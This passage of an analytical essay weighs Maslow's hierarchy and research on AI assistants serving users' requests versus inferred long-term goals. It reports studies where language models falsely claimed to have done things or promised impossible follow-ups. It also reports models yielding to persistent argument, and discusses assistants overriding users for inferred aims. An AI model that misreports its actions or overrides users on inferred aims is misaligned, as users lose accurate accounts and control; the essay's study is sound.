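Maslow also did not think that a person must satisfy one need completely before the next emerges. To illustrate, he used figures he called arbitrary to describe an average citizen who is 85 per cent satisfied in his physiological needs, 70 per cent in safety, 50 per cent in love, 40 per cent in self-esteem and 10 per cent in self-actualization. He also suggested, again as an illustration, that when one need is only 10 per cent satisfied, the next may not be visible at all, and that when it is 25 per cent satisfied,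 the next may have emerged by 5 per cent. On this view, most people are pursuing needs from all five groups at once.

Maslow listed seven exceptions to the order:

- Some people seek esteem before love, usually because they believe that others love the strong.
- Some creative people go on creating although their basic needs are unmet.
- Long deprivation, such as chronic unemployment, can lower a person's ambitions for good, so that enough food is all he asks for.
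- People starved of affection in infancy may lose the desire for it.
- People who have never gone hungry tend to underrate food.
- People don't always act on the need they feel most strongly.
- Some people give up everything for an ideal.

Two of these exceptions could describe the monument builder, and they call for different treatment. If he has never been hungry, he may be underrating food. Maslow mentions a man who gives up his job to keep his self-respect and, after starving for six months or so, is willing to take it back even if he loses that self-respect. A helper could fairly tell the builder about such people before he spends his food money. Or he may resemble the martyrs in Maslow's last exception, who hold to an ideal despite great personal sacrifice. Maslow suspected that people become capable of this partly because they had their basic needs met early in life. The budget looks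 the same in either case, so the assistant would have to ask him whether he has ever lived on £9 a week.

Maslow also named some freedoms as preconditions for satisfying the basic needs, including the freedom to do what one wishes as long as it harms nobody else. He expected people to react to a threat to these freedoms almost as if it threatened the basic needs themselves. So a helper who cited Maslow to justify blocking the builder's payment would be ignoring this part of his theory.

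### Tests of the hierarchy

In 1976 Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the research on Maslow's theory, much of which concerned people at work. Ten of the studies used factor analysis to test whether people's answers cluster into the groups Maslow described, and three asked people to rank needs. These studies gave the hierarchy only partial support. The review also looked for evidence that a person's least satisfied need comes to dominate them, but many studies that questioned people only once showed no clear sign of this, except for self-actualization.

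A more demanding test is whether satisfying one need activates the next, which researchers can check only by following the same people over time. Wahba and Bridwell found no support for this in the studies that had done so, including one in which Douglas Hall and Khalil Nougaim followed 49 young managers at AT&T for five years. They concluded that the theory was almost impossible to test. Still, salaried managers rarely go hungry, so such studies provide little evidence about severe deprivation, where Maslow expected prepotency to be strongest.

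Louis Tay and Ed Diener's 2011 study did include many people who lacked food or shelter. It used answers that 60,865 people in 123 countries gave to the Gallup World Poll between 2005 and 2010. The questions covered food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy, as well as people's ratings of their lives and their recent feelings. People whose needs were met reported higher well-being in every region of the world. Food and shelter were most closely linked to how people rated their lives, while social support and respect were most closely linked to positive feelings. Which need looks most important therefore depends partly on what researchers count as well-being.

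Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the findings suggested Maslow was "largely correct", since meeting the needs Maslow listed goes with happiness in cultures all over the world. He also described an important departure from the theory. People could report good relationships and self-actualization even if their basic and safety needs were not completely met. Each need was also linked to well-being largely independently of whether the other needs were met, so someone short of food could still benefit from having friends.

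The study is limited evidence for or against prepotency. Each person answered only once, so Tay and Diener could not observe which need anyone tried to meet first. Cheerful people may also be more likely to say that their needs are met. But the results count against ignoring someone's loneliness until their hunger is dealt with, on the theory that company does a hungry person no good.

Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010), in *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*, redesigned Maslow's hierarchy on evolutionary grounds. According to ASU News' *Maslow's pyramid gets a much needed renovation*, the bottom four levels of their version are highly compatible with his. At the top, they replaced self-actualization with finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting. They considered self-actualization interesting and important, but not an evolutionarily fundamental need. They stressed that threats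 and opportunities in a person's surroundings can make any of the motives take priority, so a well-fed parent who hears a scream from the garden stops thinking about status.

This was a theoretical proposal and drew four published commentaries. One, by Selin Kesebir, Jesse Graham and Shigehiro Oishi, argued, as Maslow had, that a theory of human needs should centre on humans and not on animals. Schaller, Neuberg and colleagues replied in *Pyramid Power* (2010) by spelling out what follows from an evolutionary analysis. The disagreement is largely about what a hierarchy of needs should explain. An evolutionary biologist may ask which motives helped people's ancestors to reproduce, while a social worker wants to know what will help a client this month, and answering one question does not answer the other.

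In a later study, *Family Matters* (2020), Ahra Ko and colleagues found that people in 27 societies generally rated caring for family as most important and finding a mate as relatively unimportant. Even students and single people, who cared more about finding a mate than others did, rated family higher. But a person who rates her children as most important may still spend most of the day earning money for food.

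### Ranking needs, pursuing them and meeting them

"Basic needs first" can mean that needs can be ranked by importance, that people pursue them in that order, or that helpers should meet them in that order. Readers of Maslow often conflate these claims, but each requires its own evidence.

A rough ranking of needs has reasonable support. Starvation does more damage than a dull job, and Tay and Diener found that food and shelter had the closest link with how people rate their lives. But the order depends on what the needs are needed for, so one has to specify that before ranking them. A ranking by how people feel from day to day would put friendship higher, and Kenrick and colleagues' evolutionary ranking does not include self-actualization.

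Maslow's own theory was about what people want and pursue, and the support for it is weak. Basic needs may come before all others for someone close to starvation, but in ordinary life people look for love, respect and meaning while their safety and health are still in doubt. The tenant is polishing an email in the week he could lose his home, perhaps partly because the email feels more manageable than going to court.

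Whether helpers should meet needs in a given order is a moral question, and evidence about motivation can't answer it alone. If people always pursued their most basic need first, they would seldom need a helper to point it out, and the tenant, for example, would already have phoned the court. The case for putting urgent needs first is strongest for people who don't follow Maslow's order, and it rests on the harm they will suffer if nobody speaks up in time.

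Ranking needs by urgency also gives a different order from Maslow's hierarchy. Maslow treats food as more basic than education, but a student with a full fridge and a scholarship form due at midnight should finish the form before she plans next week's meals. An assistant that always put food before education would get this wrong because it would ignore what she could lose by missing the deadline.

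### Hierarchies of needs in AI

Some AI researchers have used Maslow's idea to give machines needs of their own. In 2020 Qin Yang and Ramviyas Parasuraman described a hierarchy for teams of robots, in which a robot puts safety and energy before teamwork and learning. The psychological criticisms hardly affect this design, because engineers chose the order. A robot can't do anything with a flat battery, so it makes sense for it to recharge first.

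Other researchers want artificial agents to behave like people. In *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*, Yiding Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent with simulated desires, including desires for company, personal fulfilment and self-care. They drew on the theory of needs so that the agent would choose its own activities over a day. The evidence about human motivation matters more for agents like this. An agent that had to satisfy each level of need before starting on the next would never skip lunch to finish a painting, so it would be a poor model of many people.

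The criticisms matter most for an assistant that tries to work out which level a user has reached and steers him accordingly. Suppose a man mentions that he has lost his job and asks for help with a poem. An assistant that followed the hierarchy strictly might send him to the job advertisements, because the hierarchy puts income before self-expression. But Maslow's second exception covers people who create without having met their basic needs, and Tay and Diener's results suggest that the poem could do him good now. He can look at the advertisements tomorrow. If he adds that he has until midnight to claim unemployment benefit, the assistant should mention the claim first, because he could lose money he needs for rent.

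Such an assistant would also have trouble assigning requests to levels. Maslow thought that most behaviour serves several needs at once, and that a person who believes he is hungry may really be looking for comfort. A request to order a pizza could come from hunger, loneliness or a wish to impress guests. If the assistant treated its guess about the motive as fact, it would add another unreliable inferred aim to the user's profile.

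Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains a narrower rule that avoids these problems. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should point the user to emergency services or basic safety information, whatever the application's developer has told it to do. Claude has to recognise a danger to life, but it doesn't have to decide whether the user has enough love or self-esteem. If Claude wrongly thinks there is a danger, the user merely reads a phone number he didn't need and can go back to his poem.

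## The view that assistants should serve what people want on reflection

On this view, an assistant should serve people's reflective preferences, even when they ask for something else. A stronger version lets the assistant act on aims it has inferred. A more limited version, which Anderson and colleagues defend, applies only to people who opt in. They want companies to offer at least one widely accessible mode built for long-term well-being, alongside the existing default. The mode would be for conversations about relationships, habits, moral questions and hard decisions, not coding, so it wouldn't apply to the student fixing a bug at midnight unless she had chosen to be coached in programming.

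### Why approval is a poor guide to good advice

Anderson and colleagues start from the people we already trust with our problems. A good mentor doesn't praise every idea, and a therapist doesn't accept every story a client tells. People go back to them partly because they will say unwelcome things. Training an assistant on next-turn approval discourages it from saying such things.

Besides flattery, there is the problem of regret that comes too late to trace to its cause. Suppose a man discusses leaving his job with an assistant in forty conversations over a spring, resigns in June and regrets it by October. He could have rated every reply within seconds, but the regret comes once, months later, and nobody can tell which reply contributed to it. Engineers call this a credit-assignment problem. Training tends to follow whichever signal is plentiful, so ratings influence the assistant more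 than regret does, even if everyone at the company cares more about regret. Tests of single replies miss the same harms, and companies that earn money from usage have little reason to look for them.

The argument shows that approval is an incomplete measure, but whether a model trained on a longer horizon would give better advice depends on what the company uses instead of approval.

### When, who and how

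A company building such a mode would have to decide over what period to measure well-being, whose interests to count and what role the assistant should play. Anderson and colleagues call these choices *when*, *who* and *how*, and point out that companies already make all three by default. The default is to judge success by whether the user likes the reply at the end of the turn, count only the current user's satisfaction, and have the assistant comply unless a safety rule forbids it.

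In the proposed mode, the company would ask people days or weeks later about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. The company would also limit harm to people outside the conversation, such as the colleague in the angry email, whose side of the story the assistant never hears. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a *concierge* that does what she asks, a *collaborator* that thinks the problem through with her, or a *coach* that challenges her. Study modes, which offer hints instead of answers, give learners a similar choice.

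A woman who plans to run a half marathon in May might ask, on a wet February evening, for a new training plan without the long Sunday runs. The concierge rewrites the plan. The collaborator asks why Sundays don't work and perhaps moves the runs to Saturday. The coach reminds her that she wanted to finish without walking and that the long runs are her main preparation for that, then asks whether she still wants to drop them. Anderson and colleagues require the coach to give a short reason based on her stated goals or on evidence. She can overrule the coach, change the goal or switch roles.

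Someone who thinks an assistant should follow the stated request could agree with everything so far, because the woman asked for the coach. The two views conflict if the coach keeps refusing after she insists, or if the company makes coaching the default.

A company could add a coach button and leave the model's training unchanged, which would be cheaper. Anderson and colleagues reply that the button would constantly have to counteract a model that had learned to please. The same four researchers later found some support for this. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared human advice on 1,280 situations from Reddit with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. An AI judge classed between 91.3 and 99.8 per cent of the models' replies as the same reassuring type, against 46.2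 per cent of the human replies. People more often challenged the writer or stuck to practical advice.

### Training for a longer horizon

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal. The easiest to collect is a score for a single reply, based on markers that psychologists associate with well-being. A grader might check whether the reply helps someone live with uncertainty, invites them to see another person's side, and keeps sympathy separate from agreement. "That sounds painful, and one text can't tell us whether he has lost interest" would score well on the first and third markers. Grading is quick, but somebody must first check that high-scoring replies actually benefit people.

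A more expensive option is a value model, a program that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The developers can then credit each reply with the change in the prediction. Suppose the predicted chance that a user will later be glad of a conversation is 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after the first reply and 0.4 after the second. After the third and last reply, the developers wait for the actual result, which is 1 because she is glad. The credits are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.6. They add up to 0.5, the result minus the first prediction, so the assistant can't gain extra credit by lowering the prediction and then raising it again. The method spreads credit for a late result over earlier replies, but it doesn't help anyone decide what a good result is.

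The signal that is hardest to collect comes from comparing whole conversations. Developers would favour conversations that left a person with less regret, or a clearer view of her situation, over ones that left her wishing she had seen the truth sooner. They wouldn't have to work out how much each reply contributed, but they would have to wait for the outcome, and they would hear only from people who chose to report it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking users for a judgement when they receive an output and again once its consequences are visible, because people reinterpret earlier answers in light of what happened next.

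Such follow-ups are noisy and can be intrusive. To learn whether a user regrets her divorce, a company has to ask her and store her answer. Anderson and colleagues accept this and want follow-ups to be voluntary and minimal. They add that the alternative, training on engagement, also affects how people's lives go, and nobody audits those effects.

Kumar and colleagues tested the less resource-intensive end of this range on a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. They first trained it on a selection of its own replies, those whose approach best matched a human adviser's. They then rewarded it for replies that an AI judge rated highly for tone, understanding, honesty, low risk of harm and brevity. In a blinded test, 159 people with experience of giving advice ranked its replies against the original model's. The trained model's replies ranked higher 49.5 per cent of the time on what the advice-seeker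 would want now, and 56.3 per cent of the time on what would help later.

So people can tell the two apart, and a model can gain a little on the second without losing noticeably on the first. But the raters judged the new model's replies more harmful, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, though the AI judges had predicted less harm. That is a bad sign for any company that would rely on AI judges for most of its training. The raters were also predicting what would help strangers, and nobody checked how the strangers fared.

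### Railton's ideal advisor

In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the standard starting point for the view that considered wishes should count for more than the ones people act on. Someone wants to drink from a glass because she thinks it holds water, when it holds bleach. Perhaps, then, what is good for her is what she would want if she knew everything relevant. But a person who knew everything would not want to look up the times of tonight's films, because she would already know them, and looking them up may be just what the real person should do.

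Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, found a way around this problem. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) reproduces the key passage. Railton imagines a person, A, and A+, the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and no flaws in her reasoning about means and ends. He asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find herself in A's actual position. Philosophers call accounts of this kind ideal-advisor theories.

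The student's ideal advisor would spot the bug immediately, without needing a hint. She would also know how much the assignment counts, whether the lecturer grants extensions, and whether the student will go back to the exercise on Saturday. Knowing all this, the advisor might well tell the student to take the fix. An ideal-advisor theory therefore gives no general priority to long-term goals or self-improvement. It does explain how a person's request can be a mistake by her own standards, which is the least that supporters of the third view need.

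They also need permission for somebody else to act on the advice, which the theory doesn't supply. The advisor might want the student to make her own mistakes. There may also be more than one advisor. The philosopher David Sobel objected that people's outlooks change, so the fully informed version of a woman at twenty may disagree with the fully informed version of her at fifty. The LessWrong post suggests simulating many versions of a person and letting them vote and bargain. The post offers this as a way to estimate what the person values, not as a definition, and admits that none of the versions would have lived all the lives they were comparing.

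Zhuang's more basic objection, in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025), is that the account either lacks normative force or is circular. A real student may not care what an imaginary, all-knowing version of herself would want. Telling her that she should care because that version knows what is good for her assumes what the theory is meant to explain.

### Long-held desires and passing ones

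Another argument needs only a record of what the person has wanted over time, not an imaginary advisor. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, starts from the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. In the simplest version, the benefit depends on how strong the desire is when she satisfies it. A furious driver would then gain more from shouting at another motorist than a writer would from finishing a book she has moderately wanted to write for years.

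Mariqueo-Russell finds this implausible and proposes two changes. The benefit of satisfying a desire depends on the desire's average strength over its lifetime, and it increases the longer the person has held the desire. One could multiply average strength by a time weight that grows more and more slowly, so that a faint lifelong wish doesn't outweigh everything else. Suppose an ex-smoker's craving has a strength of 9 and lasts an evening, while her wish to stay off cigarettes has averaged 5 for two years. On strength alone, the craving counts for more. If an evening has a time weight of 1 and two years a weight of 3, the wish to stay off counts for more, by 15 to 9. These weights are invented, though, and if two years had a weight of 1.5, the craving would again count for more.

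Under this rule, desires count for more the longer a person has had them, so it seems a waiter could benefit a thirsty customer by bringing the water late. Mariqueo-Russell answers that the customer wants water now, so the delay frustrates both that desire and his wish to be comfortable. Someone who wants to go for a walk at some point before sunset can wait without such a loss.

Desires that fade pose a harder problem for assistants. Mariqueo-Russell counts a desire that has tripled in strength the same as one that has shrunk to a third, provided that they match in average strength and duration. An assistant that followed this rule would keep pressing a user about a novel she has slowly stopped wanting to write. Mariqueo-Russell replies that satisfying a growing desire often feels better, and that people generally want such feelings too. That may be right about well-being, but it doesn't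 help the assistant recognize when the user has outgrown a goal.

How long someone has had a desire is also an imperfect sign of whether they endorse it. A man who has wanted his father's approval for thirty years may wish he could stop wanting it. A hasty request can also serve an old desire. The student may have wanted to graduate for longer than she has wanted to program, and the fix she requests at 11:30 pm serves her wish to graduate.

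### Whether there is a reflective preference to serve

All this assumes that people have reflective preferences for an assistant to find. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form a preference only when asked about it. For example, they view a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the facts are the same. Asking about a preference therefore also influences it. A coach who asks the student whether she wants to give up on programming may get a different answer from one who asks whether she wants to stop doing something that makes her miserable.

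Kanwal and Tran distinguish passing urges from practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values, which tend to last longer. A careful assistant could ask about a goal twice, on different days and in different words, and rely only on answers that stay consistent. If none do, it has no reflective preference to serve and should go back to the request. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that no idealised version of a person has special authority over her, and that at some point "you must actively create yourself". An assistant can help someone in that position more by setting out the options than by claiming to know the answer.

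The assistant may also shape the reflective preferences it is supposed to serve. *Humans are not agents* gives an example. A man would prefer not to live past a hundred, but every year he wants to live another year. Whoever schedules his appointments must choose which of two philosophers he meets first. One would persuade him to follow his long-term preferences and the other his short-term ones, and whichever he meets first will persuade him permanently. Consulting his preferences about his preferences doesn't help, because the scheduler's choice determines what they will be. An assistant that chooses which articles, questions and reminders a person sees has a weaker form of the same power.

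An assistant can't avoid influencing people's preferences by just doing what they ask. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, so every granted request may strengthen the taste behind it. They want designers to judge a system by how it changes people's preferences over time. The July version of *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes a test of "reflective endorsement", which is how far a person still supports the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she has at the end.

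A skilled manipulator could pass that test. If a recommender turned the bus driver into a devotee of late-night comedy, he might sincerely approve afterwards. Kanwal and Tran therefore list protection against manipulation as a separate requirement. Consent beforehand would also help. If the driver agreed in January that an assistant should try to make him keener on early nights, knowing how it would do so, and still approved in December, there would be much less reason to worry that the assistant had manufactured his approval.

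### Who defines flourishing

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to mean building AI that stays safe and also actively helps people and ecosystems to flourish. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They sort theories of the good life into four families, which centre on pleasure, satisfied desires, goods such as friendship and knowledge, and excellence of character, and they decline to choose among them. But the four often conflict, and a company that trains a model has to decide how much weight to give each. For example, a retired man who happily plays online chess all day is doing well if the standard is pleasure, but perhaps he should call his brother if the standard includes friendship.

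Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to settle such questions. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to align her immediate actions with her higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which others define or enforce those goals for her. They also want many separate bodies to oversee AI values, so that no single company or government sets them for everyone. But they also suggest that an assistant's memory could put long-term projects ahead of "impulsive requests", which would require someone to decide which requests are impulsive.

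They raise questions about paternalism that remain open. When may a system resist what a user says she wants for the sake of a longer-term good it has only inferred? What if its view of what is good for her directly contradicts her preferences? Who has the standing to define flourishing, and who is responsible when the system gets it wrong?

Opting in settles part of the first question. An assistant may resist a user's request when she has authorised it to, and only as far as she has. The bold version of the view has no comparable answer, because a user hasn't authorised the assistant to act on an aim it merely inferred. The cautious version still leaves some room for influence. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels steer people, and a company that named its two settings "Growth" and "Basic" would be making part of the choice for its users.

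### Asked last week to be held to it

Opt-in modes are hardest to apply when the person who opted in wants to get out. For example, on Sunday a man asks the assistant that manages his phone to block his betting app until the end of the month, and tells it not to let him persuade it otherwise. On Thursday night, he asks it to unblock the app.

Under OpenAI's October 2025 rule, the assistant would follow Thursday's instruction, just as it would follow the student's midnight request over her September one. Anderson and colleagues would have the coach object, but they also insist that users remain free to override it, so the man could still bet at once. If the assistant follows Sunday's instruction instead, it enforces a decision he made without knowing what would happen on Thursday.

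Applying Mariqueo-Russell's rule means considering how long the man has wanted something rather than when he asked for it. If he has wanted to stop gambling for three years, the block expresses a long-standing desire, and Thursday's urge resembles the short-lived cravings of the recovering addicts Mariqueo-Russell mentions. But if he set the block an hour after losing £200, having never wanted to stop before, Sunday's resolution could be the passing mood.

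The assistant should therefore ask what has changed. Perhaps the app holds £300 that he needs for tomorrow's rent. That is an urgent need, and the assistant can help him withdraw the money and then restore the block. Or a match may be starting in ten minutes, which is the situation he set the block for. He may also say he has thought it over and no longer wants to quit, but a man with a craving could say the same, and the assistant can't reliably tell the difference by asking more questions.

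A waiting period works better. Suppose that on Sunday he also decided he could lift the block by asking once and confirming 24 hours later. If he asks on Thursday night, he can't confirm until Friday night, when the match is over. If he still wants the app back then, the assistant unblocks it without further argument. He can still end the block, just not immediately, and he set that limit himself. If he really had changed his mind on Thursday, he missed one evening of betting.

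Fixing the rule in advance also matters because models tend to give way to repeated argument. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, wrote 250 scenarios in which a person's immediate preference conflicts with a long-term goal. One copy of the model Qwen3 235B defended the goal while another, playing the user, argued against it for ten rounds. The defender increasingly sided with the immediate preference as the rounds went on, and did so more often when the other copy drew on made-up personal experiences. Both sides were simulated, and the defender was allowed to reconsider, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would succeed. It does suggest that a man who wants to bet may get his way by persisting if the coach has full discretion, which a timer in the software would prevent.

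### What a commitment device can do

The betting block is a commitment device, an arrangement that holds a person to an earlier decision. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" devices, which change a person's incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove options. A coach who argues is at most a soft device. The block looks like a hard one, but he can delete the assistant, borrow a phone or walk to a betting shop. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that commitments built into an AI agent have the same limit, since the user may be able to shut the agent down. The assistant might do more good by helping him set up a safeguard it doesn't control, such as a gambling block at his bank or an agreement that his sister will hold his card.

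That weakness is some comfort when the assistant is wrong, because a user held back by mistake can get around the block. It also makes the terms of the arrangement more important than the strength of the block. Before the mode starts, the user should state the goal in their own words, what the assistant may withhold, when the arrangement ends, how they can leave early, and which emergencies suspend it. The assistant should also say so whenever it is holding something back, because a user who agrees to a block hasn't agreed to be overridden without being told.

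Many chatbots run only when the user writes, so one that promises to check on him on Saturday may have no way to do so. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave language models 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and callbacks. When four small open models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9 per cent of their replies promised something impossible or claimed to have done something they hadn't. The figure for the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4 per cent, mostly because it declined or asked questions. Even with a suitable tool, every model sometimes promised to act but didn't use the tool. A user who relies on such a promise may be worse off than one who set his own alarm, because he thinks the assistant will follow up.

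## Whether an assistant can know what someone wants on reflection

Someone who opts into coaching tells the assistant which goal to defend. Most users never do this, so an assistant meant to serve their reflective preferences has to infer them from clicks, messages and saved memory. These records often conflict. The bus driver saves Spanish lessons but watches comedy clips, and software that counts his clicks will register a preference for comedy. A better method would allow for the chance that he chooses badly by his own standards, but it would then need a way to tell his bad choices from his good ones.

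### Reading preferences from inconsistent choices

Researchers usually infer preferences by assuming that people choose what they value most, apart from random mistakes, and then looking for the values that make the observed choices likely. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that people's mistakes are not random. A man who smokes every day and wishes he could quit makes the same mistake each time. Software that treats mistakes as random may predict his smoking accurately, but it will conclude that he wants to smoke.

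Their model therefore includes a mistake, hyperbolic discounting. A reward that is *d* days away counts for 1 / (1 + *kd*) of its full value, where a higher *k* means a more impatient person. With *k* = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the $100 is worth 3.23 and the $110 is worth 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110. When day 30 arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

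Evans and colleagues apply this to a person walking to lunch. The short route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop, and a longer route avoids it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that donuts give her 10 units of pleasure on arrival and cost her 8 one step later, for a total of 2. The café gives her 3 on arrival and 6 one step later, for a total of 9. The donut shop is three steps from her starting point and the café is five. With *k* = 1 and delays measured in steps, her choices look like this:

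- At the start, donuts are worth 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 and the café is worth 3/6 + 6/7 = 1.36, so she sets off for the café.
- At the door of the donut shop, donuts are worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 3/3 + 6/4 = 2.5, so she goes in.
- If she foresees this, she can take the longer route of seven steps. From the start that is worth 3/8 + 6/9 = 1.04, which still beats 0.9.

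Evans and colleagues call a walker who doesn't foresee the temptation Naive and one who does Sophisticated. An observer can learn a lot from the detour around the donut shop, because someone who simply preferred donuts would have no reason to take it.

They then gave the model three lunches. The walker ate donuts twice and reached the café once, by the detour. The model put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59, even though she ate donuts more often. To see how one lunch can outweigh two, suppose a café-lover who is tempted by donuts eats them on half of her trips and takes the detour on 30 per cent, while a donut-lover eats donuts on 90 per cent and takes the detour at random on 5 per cent. The three lunches then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 for the café-lover and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.041 for the donut-lover. If both types were equally likely beforehand, the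 chance that she is a café-lover is now about 65 per cent. This result depends on how much random behaviour the observer expects. If donut-lovers take the detour on 10 per cent of their trips, the chance falls to 48 per cent.

Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so the judges may have been evenly split. In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations of a single walk, and more of them mentioned a false belief (perhaps she was heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed) or a plain preference than mentioned temptation. The walker was a figure on a grid with no real preferences, so the experiments could test only whether the model agreed with human judges. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than that.

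Still, the detour suggests what an assistant should look for. The student's September instruction not to give her solutions is similar to the detour, since she had little reason to write it unless she expected to be tempted. The driver's watch-later list is weaker evidence, because saving a lesson takes almost no effort.

### Why more behaviour doesn't settle the question

An assistant can't resolve the ambiguity just by watching someone for longer. It must also make assumptions about how the person errs, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

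Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two components. A reward function *R* gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which includes all her biases and weaknesses, turns those values into behaviour. Her behaviour in every possible situation is then *p*(*R*), and an observer has to work out both components from it. Evans and colleagues made this manageable by allowing only a few kinds of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if the observer allows any kind.

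The proof takes one line. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the behaviour observed, so every reward function fits. The driver's late-night clips fit all of these accounts:

- He wants to watch clips and chooses perfectly.
- He wants to sleep and gives in to temptation.
- He wants nothing in particular and acts from habit.
- He wants to avoid clips and always picks the option that is worst by his own standards.

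Each account can be extended to predict everything he will ever do. Another year of data wouldn't rule any of them out, because the proof already assumes the observer knows how he would act in every situation.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a description, and find that this doesn't help identify what someone wants. The account on which a man wants exactly what he does is very short, since it needs only a record of his behaviour and one extra instruction. Any sensible account also has an opposite that is almost as short. If a program describes a man who wants sleep and pursues it imperfectly, a programmer can reverse both what he wants and how he acts on it. The two changes cancel out, so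 the new program predicts the same behaviour from a man who wants to stay awake.

A believable account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects this man. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but do not prove it. The result also holds only for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, though ordinary languages meet that condition.

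People guess one another's aims all the time and often agree, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this requires shared "normative assumptions", which people didn't learn from observation alone. Examples might be that exhaustion makes judgement worse, or that hardly anyone wants to lose their home. An assistant's guess about the driver can therefore be sensible, but it rests partly on assumptions that somebody built into the assistant or its training data, and the driver may not share them.

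Restricting the kinds of mistake we assume people make helps less than one might expect. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied people who discount the future unevenly, as in the donut example. They found that such a person's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about her preferences to identify the best course of action for her.

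The choice of assumptions matters most for higher-order desires. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, discuss Sherlock, an unwilling addict. If irrationality is just inconsistency among preferences, as in standard economic theory, an AI could remove the inconsistency by helping him quit or by helping him stop wanting to quit. Calling his desire to quit second-order gives the AI no reason to favour it. Sparks and Wright take an alternative from Aristotle, in which Sherlock's considered judgement shows what his aim is and he takes drugs because his self-control fails. That fits most people's view of addiction, but it gives his judgement priority by assumption. The same approach would also have the AI decide that a contented miser has the wrong goal, which Sparks and Wright acknowledge is paternalistic.

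### Evidence that narrows the guess

Knowing how someone reached a decision can help show what they want when the decision alone doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, and Bob, who has been betting very confidently, can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold both tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will win. These aims are opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer who knew whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner could tell which aim she had.

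People sometimes tell an assistant part of their reasoning. If the student writes "I'd love to work this out, but it's due in half an hour", she shows how she is weighing the two aims, which a request for the fix alone would not do. Her choices at other times are also evidence of what she wants. If she asks for complete solutions even on free afternoons, lack of time is a poor explanation for tonight's request.

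What people say is also behaviour, so the proof applies to it too unless we assume that they usually mean what they say. That assumption is much easier to accept than a detailed theory of someone's biases. It can fail when a person wants to make a good impression or has never thought about the question, and as Kanwal and Tran's review showed, the wording of a question can change the answer. But the person can at least correct a misunderstanding.

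### How well current systems guess

The most ambitious systems track everything a person does on a computer. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes one that turns emails or screenshots into plain sentences about the user, each with a confidence score. From a wedding invitation, for example, it might infer with high confidence that the user has been invited to a friend's wedding, and with low confidence that she needs to rent a suit. When new evidence arrives, the system retrieves related sentences and revises them.

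Eighteen people gave the system their last 200 emails and then judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76 per cent as accurate, including all the statements with the highest confidence. Simpler versions, which couldn't retrieve earlier statements, were about as accurate, at 73 and 74 per cent.

An assistant can't learn from accuracy alone which statements to trust, so the researchers also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth, where a correct statement counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A perfect score is 0, and a system that always gave a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, clearly better than the 0.36 for a version without retrieval, but a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18. The confidence scores may therefore have added little information beyond the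 average hit rate, except at the top of the scale.

In a second test, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. Accuracy was similar, at 79 per cent, but the Brier score was 0.28, slightly worse than answering 0.5 every time. Most of the error came from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence because a cautious assistant asks more questions. One person in the email study found that the system had confidently inferred interests from a phishing email.

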